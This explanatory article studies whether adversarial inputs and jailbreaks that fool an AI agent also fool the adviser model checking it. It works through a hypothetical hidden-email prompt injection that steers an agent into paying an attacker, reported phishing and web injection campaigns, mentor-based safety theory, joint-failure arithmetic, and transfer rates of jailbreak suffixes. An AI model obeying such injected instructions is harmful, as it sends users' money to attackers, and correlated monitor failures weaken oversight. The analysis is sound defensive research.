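# Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks that transfer between AI models, and whether fooling an AI agent also fools its AI adviser

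## Why an agent's adviser might be fooled by the same input

An input built to make one machine-learning model fail often works on others too, which researchers call transfer. An altered image that one classifier gets wrong may also fool a classifier the attacker has never used, and a prompt that gets one company's chatbot to break its rules may work on a competitor's. For years, transfer mattered mainly because attackers could practise on a model they owned before trying one they did not. It has since become a design problem for AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as sending messages or running code. Some developers now have the agent consult a second AI model, called an adviser, before it acts, but an input that fools the agent might also fool the adviser.

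Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads its inbox and pays invoices. One email contains an ordinary-looking invoice, along with instructions, hidden from human readers, for any AI system to send money to a particular account. The agent reads the email, prepares the payment and asks a second model whether to proceed. The second model reads everything the agent has seen so far, including that email. It may notice that something is wrong, or it may approve the payment.

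Both parts of the case resemble real attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

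According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, a Claude model can consult a second, typically stronger model at key moments, and this adviser receives the full conversation, including every tool call and result. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* says the adviser returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal" and never calls tools itself. The adviser must rank at or above the model it advises, so only Fable 5.1 can advise Fable 5.1, the highest-ranked model in the documentation's table. Anthropic suggests pairing one Opus model with another for high-stakes tasks "where an independent check matters more than cost". It is unclear how independent the check is when a copy of the same model reads the same input.

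The attack fools the agent if the agent proposes the attacker's payment, and it fools the adviser if the adviser approves that payment. The hidden text may steer the adviser directly, as it steered the agent. Or the adviser may ignore the hidden instructions but still believe the false story about the invoice and approve the payment, perhaps because the agent's notes, written after it read the email, treat the debt as genuine.

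### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for this field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers had shown by 2004, before today's neural networks, that such inputs exist for simple spam filters.

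A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The model's own user types it and wants the forbidden output.

Prompt injection exploits applications that place untrusted text next to trusted instructions. Attacks on agents are usually indirect: the attacker leaves instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read while working. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content and never has to contact the agent. The victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the way language models take in data and instructions through a single channel. They liken it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack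 in which a database runs untrusted text as a command. An adviser that reads the agent's whole conversation takes in the attacker's text through the same kind of channel.

Evidence about jailbreaks applies only partly to the email case. Paying an invoice is routine work that models aren't trained to refuse. The agent's mistake is following an order from someone with no authority to give it, and a model that is very hard to jailbreak could still make that mistake.

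Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can calculate which small change to the input will push the output furthest in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can still search by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries against image classifiers. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know a model's architecture but not its weights.

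Attackers can use transfer when they lack the access needed to develop an attack directly on the target model. They develop it on a source model, which may be their own imitation of the target or a model whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on the target. In the email case, the agent is the source and the adviser is the target, even if the attacker has never heard of the adviser, so an attack can transfer without anyone intending it.

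### What theories of cautious agents assume about a mentor

A formal literature supports the advice that a cautious agent should ask before acting. In that literature, the adviser is called a mentor. A system that learns by trial and error finds out which actions are disastrous by taking them, which doesn't work when even one disaster is unacceptable. A mentor can supply the missing knowledge with less harm.

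Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, say 95 percent, and judges every plan by the worst outcome among them. Such an agent avoids novelty, so it would learn little alone. It therefore hands the decision to a mentor whenever every plan looks worthless in the worst case, or when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do better by a sufficient margin. Over time the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

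Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before and can be recognised within a chosen limit on computation. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, the agent never causes such an event for the first time. Here w is the weight that the agent's starting beliefs give to a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. If β is high enough, that world stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event scores zero.

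The theorem allows the event to happen if the mentor chooses the action, so its protection depends on the mentor's reliability. Cohen and Hutter formally require only that the mentor's policy belong to a countable set that the agent considers possible, which doesn't guarantee that the mentor is safe. To read the theorem as ruling out a catastrophe, they also suppose that "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe". In the formalism, the mentor's choice can depend on the same full history of observations that the agent has, so a malicious email in that history reaches both of them.

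The theoretical mentor also differs from the adviser in the email case in that it takes over and picks the action, while the adviser judges an action that the agent has already proposed. Cohen and Hutter discuss schemes in which a mentor watches and steps in, and remark that the mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one it could be trusted never to take itself. A second model handling the inbox alone might never think of paying a stranger, but it might approve the payment if asked about it with an invoice attached and a colleague's notes in support.

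Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work with a different model and arrive at a similar dependence. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what it would do with that same input. The mentor has a fixed policy, which need not be the best one. Let aₜ be the chance that the agent's choice in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and mₜ the chance that the mentor's would. The agent's regret over n rounds is

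R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

and the aim is to bring R to zero while asking less and less often. That is not possible in general. Any method whose rate of asking falls to zero has, in the worst case, a regret that approaches 1, which means near-certain catastrophe in a world where the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues then show that it becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn and if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones.

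Regret compares the agent only with the mentor, so an agent that asked in every round would have zero regret, however bad the advice. If the hidden text fools the mentor too, an agent that follows the mentor loses the money but incurs no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero, and they think high-stakes applications need a mentor "who is almost always safe". Where no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

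"Almost always safe" is a demanding standard because the risk accumulates over rounds. A mentor with a 99.9 percent chance of being safe in each round has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand rounds without catastrophe. To raise that to 99 percent, it could fail in only about one round in 100,000. It must meet this standard on the inputs that actually occur, and in the harsher version of the model, an adversary chooses each input based on everything that has happened so far.

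Adversarial inputs also make it harder to satisfy the assumption about similar situations, which says that the loss from using the mentor's answer to a nearby input is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose a mentor refuses a fraudulent invoice sent by email but pays the same invoice once someone has added a line of hidden text. The two emails are close together but the mentor's answers have very different consequences, so L must be large, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L. The assumption only needs to hold under some numerical description of the inputs, and a description that placed the doctored email far from the original would keep L small. The agent would then treat the doctored email as unfamiliar and ask the mentor for help, but the email would still fool the mentor.

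Neither work is about prompt injection, and the mentors in their motivating examples are mostly people. Plaut and colleagues mention a doctor supervising AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. People fall for fraud too, but they don't follow instructions in text they cannot see. Once a language model replaces the person, we need separate evidence that the mentor is reliable on hostile inputs.

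### The probability that both fail

The quantity at issue is the probability of joint failure, where agent and adviser both go wrong on the same case:

P(both fooled) = P(agent fooled) × P(adviser fooled given agent fooled)

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any pair of models. The adviser's ordinary failure rate can be used as the last term only if the two models fail independently, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models which screen another model's inputs and outputs "may have correlated failures to the main models that they are monitoring".

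For a sense of scale, take a large public contest in attacking agents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks that buried the instruction in otherwise legitimate content succeeded in 3.4 percent of 103,305 attempts. Now imagine 10,000 malicious emails, of which 340 fool the agent. Suppose that the adviser, tested separately on the same 10,000, also falls for 340. The two models have the same failure rate, and that rate leaves the joint failure almost entirely open:

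| Overlap between the two sets of 340 | Emails that fool both | Adviser fooled, given agent fooled | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| As much as chance would give | about 12 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Half | 170 | 50% | 1.7% |
| Complete | 340 | 100% | 3.4% |

In the bottom row, the adviser prevents nothing, yet ordinary mail would make its record look even better. If it also handled 990,000 harmless messages correctly, its error rate over the full million would drop to 0.034 percent. A developer could then truthfully advertise the adviser as 99.97 percent accurate, even though it is wrong about every email that fools the agent.

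The adviser's overall failure rate does limit how many of the agent's failures it can miss, because the two models cannot fail together more often than the adviser fails. If only 34 of the 10,000 malicious emails fooled the adviser, it could miss at most 34 of the agent's 340 failures, or 10 percent. A much more robust adviser therefore helps even if every email that fools it also fools the agent, whereas one about as robust as the agent could miss nearly all of the agent's failures.

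The two models' failures can overlap even if the models are not alike. Suppose that 9,000 of the emails are crude and fool each model 0.5 percent of the time, while the other 1,000 are skilful and succeed 29.5 percent of the time. Each model still falls for about 340. Even if the failures are fully independent within each group, about 87 emails fool both models, so the adviser fails on roughly 26 percent of the emails that fooled the agent, more than seven times its average rate. The rate is higher because most of the emails that fooled the agent are skilful ones.

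Researchers estimate the last term in the formula by measuring a transfer rate. They replay attacks that fooled one model against another and calculate the share that also fool the second. This rate is a close estimate only if the second model does the adviser's job. An attack that makes a second agent send money might not make a reviewer approve the payment, and an attack could also fool the reviewer but not the agent.

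The formula also assumes that the agent consults the adviser. In Anthropic's tool, the working model decides when to do so, and no setting forces a call. An attack that leads the agent to skip the consultation therefore doesn't have to fool the adviser. A system that requires the adviser's approval for every payment prevents the agent from skipping it. Only then does protection depend entirely on the conditional probability.

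There are four views on how likely the adviser is to be fooled by the same input. The first is that models trained on similar data come to rely on the same features and so share the weaknesses that go with them. The second is that transfer depends on the attack and the pair of models, and often fails. A third, more pessimistic view is that a determined attacker doesn't need transfer, because they can attack the adviser directly with some extra effort. The fourth is that what the adviser sees and is asked matters more than which model it is. Google has built on this last idea in its browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the model that vets each action sees only metadata about the action, never the untrusted page.

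## The case from image classifiers: models learn the same fragile features

The idea that models share weaknesses because they learn the same features comes from work on image classifiers, most of it from 2013 to 2019. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". It does far less than an agent reading email, but it is easier to study because researchers can measure exactly how much an attack changes a picture, and a person can confirm that the right answer hasn't changed.

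### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image, and that the altered image often fooled other networks too. They also trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that the networks had no training images in common. A network trained on one half misclassified 5.9 percent of the digits altered to fool a network trained on the other half, and 43 percent when the researchers amplified the same changes. The second network was vulnerable to changes in the same direction, but changes just large enough to fool the first rarely fooled it.

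Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models fooled by the same image often agree on the wrong answer. They altered images of digits to fool one deep network and showed them to a much simpler classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The simpler classifier got many of the images right, so it repeated the deep network's mistake on only 54.6 percent of all the images that had fooled that network. A third kind of model, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned, repeated the mistake on 16 percent. Researchers at the time suspected that adversarial examples came from overfitting or from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but either explanation would give different models little reason to make the same mistakes.

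In the invoice case, the attacker needs the adviser to make the same mistake as the agent and approve one particular payment. An adviser that was merely confused might reject it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged the outputs of twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. In this test, averaging gave almost no protection against attacks on a single network. The averaged output was wrong on 87.9 percent of digits altered to fool just one of the twelve, compared with 91.1 percent of digits altered to fool all twelve.

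Nicolas Papernot and others made transfer a practical attack by training an imitation of the target model on the target's answers to queries, as *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes.

### Why a change that hurts one model hurts another

An image classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers. Its loss, J, measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss, g, points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest, and its length, ‖g‖, is the rate of increase in that direction.

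Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add the results to get a score. Many tiny changes to the input can therefore produce a large change in the score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker shifts every number by 0.007 in whichever direction helps the attack. The score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

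The same linear approximation shows when an attack should transfer. Let g_source and g_target be the two models' gradients at the same image, with an angle θ between them. An attacker who can only compute the source's gradient makes a change δ of length ε in that direction:

δ = ε × g_source / ‖g_source‖

For a small change, the target's loss rises by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with δ. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them, so

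J_target(x + δ) − J_target(x) ≈ g_target · δ = ε ‖g_target‖ cos θ

On the source itself the angle is zero and the rise is ε‖g_source‖. The effect on the target therefore depends on the size of the change, the target's own sensitivity and how closely the two gradients line up. Suppose that ‖g_target‖ is 4 and that the target gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by 2:

| Angle θ between the gradients | cos θ | Rise in the target's loss when ε = 1 | ε needed to fool the target |
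|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 85° | 0.09 | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | no size is enough |

At 30 degrees, the attacker needs a change only about 15 percent larger than for a direct attack on the target. At 60 degrees, the change must be twice as large. At 85 degrees, it must be more than eleven times as large, and people may notice it. Past 90 degrees, the attack makes the target more accurate.

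In a space with so many dimensions, most pairs of directions are almost exactly at right angles. With 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003. Attacks would therefore hardly ever transfer between models with unrelated gradients, and even an angle of 85 degrees would show that two models have something in common. The formula also fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they amplified their changes, since a larger ε can make up for a smaller cosine.

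The formula doesn't explain why two models' gradients should align. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. Different samples of the data give that classifier roughly the same weights, because learning methods generalise. They acknowledged that this explains only some of the mistakes that transfer between models.

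The linear approximation also holds only close to a given image. The gradients of different large classifiers can be nearly perpendicular at an image even when attacks transfer between the models, partly because a larger change reaches regions where the gradients differ from those at the original image. Less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, which suggests that linearity is not the whole explanation.

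### How much two models' weak directions overlap

A gradient is a single direction, but changing an input in other directions can also fool the model if they lean far enough towards the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proved a limit on how many of these directions can be at right angles to one another, so that none is a mixture of the others. If a direction needs at least a fraction α of the gradient's effect to fool the model, the maximum is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. For example, there can be up to 44 when α is 0.15. The limit falls as the model becomes harder to fool, because α is then larger.

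The experiment used two networks of different depth trained on MNIST. The source network had an average of 44.28 harmful directions per image, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. The often-quoted figure of about 25 dimensions comes from this result. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99 percent of the time and the target 89 percent. An attacker who knew nothing about the target could therefore pick almost any point in a fairly large region and probably succeed.

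Two convolutional networks, a type better suited to images, shared a much smaller proportion of their harmful directions. On average, only 2.24 of the source's 15.18 harmful directions transferred, or about 15 percent, compared with 56 percent for the simpler pair. Yet an attack along the source's gradient, the direction an attacker is most likely to use, still transferred 68 percent of the time.

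Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move before each model changes its answer. In the adversarial direction, a source network changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and the distance for a second network differed by an average of 0.32. The attack they used moved images by 5, far enough to take most of them past both points. This was still true when the second network had been trained on adversarial examples, which widened the average gap to 0.63.

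One of their attacks used no source model. They took MNIST images of 3s and 7s, averaged each class and shifted every image a fixed distance towards the average of the other class. People could still read the digits, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 percent for a linear model and from 99.3 to 43 percent for a deep network. A convolutional network held up better, falling from 99.9 to 76 percent. Since the attack was built entirely from the data, the models' shared weakness must have come at least partly from the data too.

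Tramèr and colleagues used the same two digits to show that transfer can fail. They began with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98 percent accurate, and over 60 percent of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so that the sign of their product identified the digit. Only the quadratic model could use this product, and neither pixel carries any information alone.

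After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but in different ways. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, and ordinary attacks on the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one. Attacks therefore don't always transfer between two accurate but fragile models. They failed to transfer here because the models relied on different features, a difference Tramèr and colleagues had to create by altering the images. Even then, an attacker could fool both models by combining the two attacks.

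### Useful features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known version of the shared-feature view. They argued that images contain faint patterns that help predict the right answer but that people don't notice. Because training rewards accuracy, a classifier uses these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then reverse the patterns without changing anything a person would see.

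They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average by at least ρ, where ρ is positive:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees by at least γ after the attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

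A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. Suppose two features each equal +1 or −1 on natural images and match the label 90 percent of the time. Both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can move one feature's value by at most 0.1, its usefulness stays at 0.7 or above. If the attacker can move the other feature's value by 1.5, its usefulness can drop to −0.7, which means it now points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training favors neither feature, because both predict the label equally well on natural images.

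To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only these features would reliably help a classifier label the test images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose another class and altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

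In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the new label at random, so what a person could see in the picture was almost unrelated to the label. In the other, they relabeled every class as the next one. The visible content then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and a classifier that relied on it would fail on ordinary photographs. They repeated both versions on a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

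| Training set | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 or 11 percent. The new classifiers had learned to recognise real dogs and cats from pictures that a person would call mislabelled, so the alterations must have contained information about the classes that also holds for ordinary photographs. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, training on them would not have helped the new classifiers on the test.

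Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile features. They used a classifier trained to resist attacks to rebuild the training images, keeping mainly the features that classifier used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with 85.4 percent accuracy normally and 48.2 percent under small attacks. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25 percent normally, but only 4.5 percent under the same attacks. The data had a large effect on robustness even though the training method was the same.

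If fragile features are part of the data, separately trained models should learn many of the same ones, and an attack that reverses them in one model should reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network architectures. They made relabelled images with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, following the fixed rule. Then they trained each architecture on those images and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often attacks made for the ResNet-50 fooled the resulting model. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the relabelled images were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks.

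This experiment links transfer to the features themselves, because a model that can learn the features in the ResNet-50's attacks is also fooled by them. However, the experiment tested only five architectures, all of them image networks trained for the same task. The result also means that architecture matters even when the training data are the same, because some networks learn a given fragile feature less readily than others.

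### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses to this work in August 2019. Among them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the objection most relevant to transfer. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. This screened out weaknesses the networks shared. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained network.

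| Limit on the alteration | Method | Fooled the source | Produced the same wrong class on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one pixel value | Standard attack | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Largest change to any one pixel value | Nakkiran's construction | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Total length of the change | Standard attack | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Total length of the change | Nakkiran's construction | 99.3% | 1.7% |

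Almost every alteration still worked on the network it was made for, but almost none worked on other networks. A network can evidently have many weaknesses that another lacks, even when both have the same architecture and training images.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, using the limit on individual pixel values. The new network labelled only 2.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and it gave 75.9 percent the label that the fixed rule had attached to their true class. It had learned from the visible content because the alterations gave it nothing else to learn. With standard attacks, 23.7 percent of its answers were correct and 40.4 percent followed the rule, so the visible content still had more influence than the hidden patterns. When the limit was on total length, the hidden patterns had slightly more influence, with 33.2 percent of answers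 correct and 27.3 percent following the rule.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve the task and withstand very large changes to the images. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, and a shift of just 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training early, so the weakness came from overfitting and not from useful patterns in the data.

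In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a model's bugs would not remove every adversarial example. They also thought that Nakkiran's result strengthened the link between useful features and transfer, because a new network could learn nothing about the true classes from the alterations that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of learning and transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend line.

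Other responses questioned how much the relabelling experiment proved. Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) calculated that at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy from randomly relabelled images could come from faint traces of robust features in the alterations. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the fixed-rule version guards against this, since robust features there point to the wrong class. Wallace (*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, 2019) trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on the ordinary test set. Wallace saw the original result as one model learning from another's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accepted much of that description, but argued that a new model could learn to classify real images from those errors only if the errors reflected useful features.

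The reply on transfer is convincing for attacks found in the usual way. Nakkiran needed ten additional networks to exclude the shared weaknesses, whereas a standard search finds them by default. An attacker has no reason to exclude them, and good reason to keep them if a second model might be checking the first. Still, the standard attack with a limit on how much each pixel can change failed to produce the intended class in a second, nearly identical network on almost half of the images it was tried on. If an agent and its adviser behaved like that pair, the adviser would catch close to half of the attacks that fooled the agent.

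### Features packed into overlapping directions

Ilyas and colleagues located fragility in the data and said little about how a network stores what it learns. A more recent explanation starts from storage. A network encodes each input as a list of internal activations, and many researchers think that each concept it recognises corresponds to a direction in the space of those activations. There are usually more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Packing in extra concepts by letting their directions overlap is called superposition. ("Feature" in this literature means one of these internal concepts, which is narrower than the definition Ilyas and colleagues used.)

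The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a hundred concepts each overlap with "truck" by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the network's reading of "truck". Together they add 1, as much as if "truck" were fully active. To a person, the change looks like noise because the hundred concepts have nothing to do with trucks.

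*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that, as superposition formed in small artificial networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. It suggested that superposition "could arguably predict" transfer, but described its role in practical adversarial vulnerability as uncertain. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

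In their toy networks, which squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, vulnerability rose almost in step with the number of features per dimension. They also examined ResNet18, a real image classifier, using a tool that estimates which features are active. In its last group of layers, about 126 features were active on ordinary images and 351 on images altered by a strong attack, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But nobody can yet adjust the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes only from toy networks. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the idea as a proposed explanation.

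Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. In the truck example, the attack depends on which concepts overlap with "truck" and whether each overlap is positive or negative. If a second network has the same pattern of overlaps, the hundred small effects add up there too. If its overlaps are random, the effects mostly cancel out, and their total is typically around 0.1 in either direction.

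Two networks can have identical weaknesses even if their weights are entirely different. Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating or reflecting a network's whole arrangement of features leaves the best attack on the input unchanged, because the angles between the features stay the same.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the network must identify which class has the most. The network has fewer internal dimensions than there are classes, so its representations of the classes must overlap. They varied how strongly the evidence for different classes tended to occur together. For each kind of data, they then compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting points.

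| Evidence for different classes | How the networks arranged the classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Differently from one network to the next | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
| Linked across all classes in a fixed cycle | Almost identically | 98% |

Separate networks converge on the same arrangement, up to rotation, when the evidence is strongly correlated, because only one arrangement then works well. If the evidence is independent, many arrangements work equally well and each network learns its own. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, overlap was no longer necessary, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

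Real image classifiers match the theory less closely. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image model, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. When the layer had only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The correlation rose again in networks without a narrow layer when a common penalty on large weights led them to use fewer dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial weakness but is not the only possible cause.

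This account could complement the one from Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that networks trained to resist attacks drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and less overlap between them. In its experiments, networks dropped the features that interfered most with the others. The fragile features in the data may often be the same ones that overlap inside the network.

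The two accounts differ on what could protect an adviser. If a feature is fragile because of the data, any model that relies on it has the same weakness, so the adviser would have to rely on different features. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. An adviser could then learn the same features as the agent and still resist the attack if it arranged them differently. Ordinary training may not produce different arrangements. On real photographs, the patterns of overlap in separately trained networks had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 with one another, although those networks shared an architecture and differed only in their random starting points.

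## The case from language models: similar representations, similar weaknesses

Some jailbreaks found on one language model work on others, which is more surprising than transfer between image classifiers. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs are likely to rely on the same features. Language models from rival companies are less likely to, because each company chooses its own training text and its own way of teaching the model to refuse. Attackers also have less freedom with text, because they can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word.

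### Suffixes found on small models and tried on commercial ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on small open models for adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often meaningless to people, that lead a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They then attached the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial chatbots that they had not used in the search. They reported success rates from 87.9 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2.

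The highest rates credit the attacker with a success if any of several suffixes worked. A single suffix did much less well, as the detailed results show (they put the top figure for GPT-3.5 slightly lower):

| Chatbot | Request alone | With one suffix found on four open models | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
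| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks poorly because their search had used Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers and so, in effect, an imitation of the target. They also thought that a content filter in front of the Claude chat service might have blocked some attacks. To test the first explanation, they proposed training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks developed on those transferred better.

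These chatbots are now several generations old. Later researchers often failed to reproduce such high rates of suffix transfer, but the idea about imitation has held up better.

### A measure of how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran something close to the proposed test on open models. They suspected that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input. If so, two models that represent inputs alike should share those flaws, even if their developers used different methods to train them to refuse.

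Testing this requires a measure of how similar two models are. A model represents a prompt as a vector, often of several thousand activations. Angell and colleagues worked out which prompts each model represents close together, then measured how closely the results for the two models matched. Comparing the vectors number by number would be useless, because they may have different lengths and the 500th number in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in another.

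Suppose there are only four prompts, and we record the nearest neighbour of each one in the agent's model and in the adviser's.

| Prompt | Nearest in the agent's model | Nearest in the adviser's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Converting grams to ounces | Solving an equation | Bread recipe |
| Solving an equation | Converting grams to ounces | Converting grams to ounces |

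Each row gives one link per model, from a prompt to its nearest neighbour. Three links appear in both models, and five different links appear in at least one. The similarity score is the first number divided by the second:

overlap = (links in both models) / (links in either model) = 3/5 = 0.6

Angell and colleagues compared models by recording each model's 100 nearest neighbours for each of 10,000 everyday instructions. A score of 0.5 means two models agree on about 67 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, and higher scores were rare among the pairs they tested. Two unrelated models would score about 0.005. All the instructions were harmless, so the models could not score highly just by refusing the same topics.

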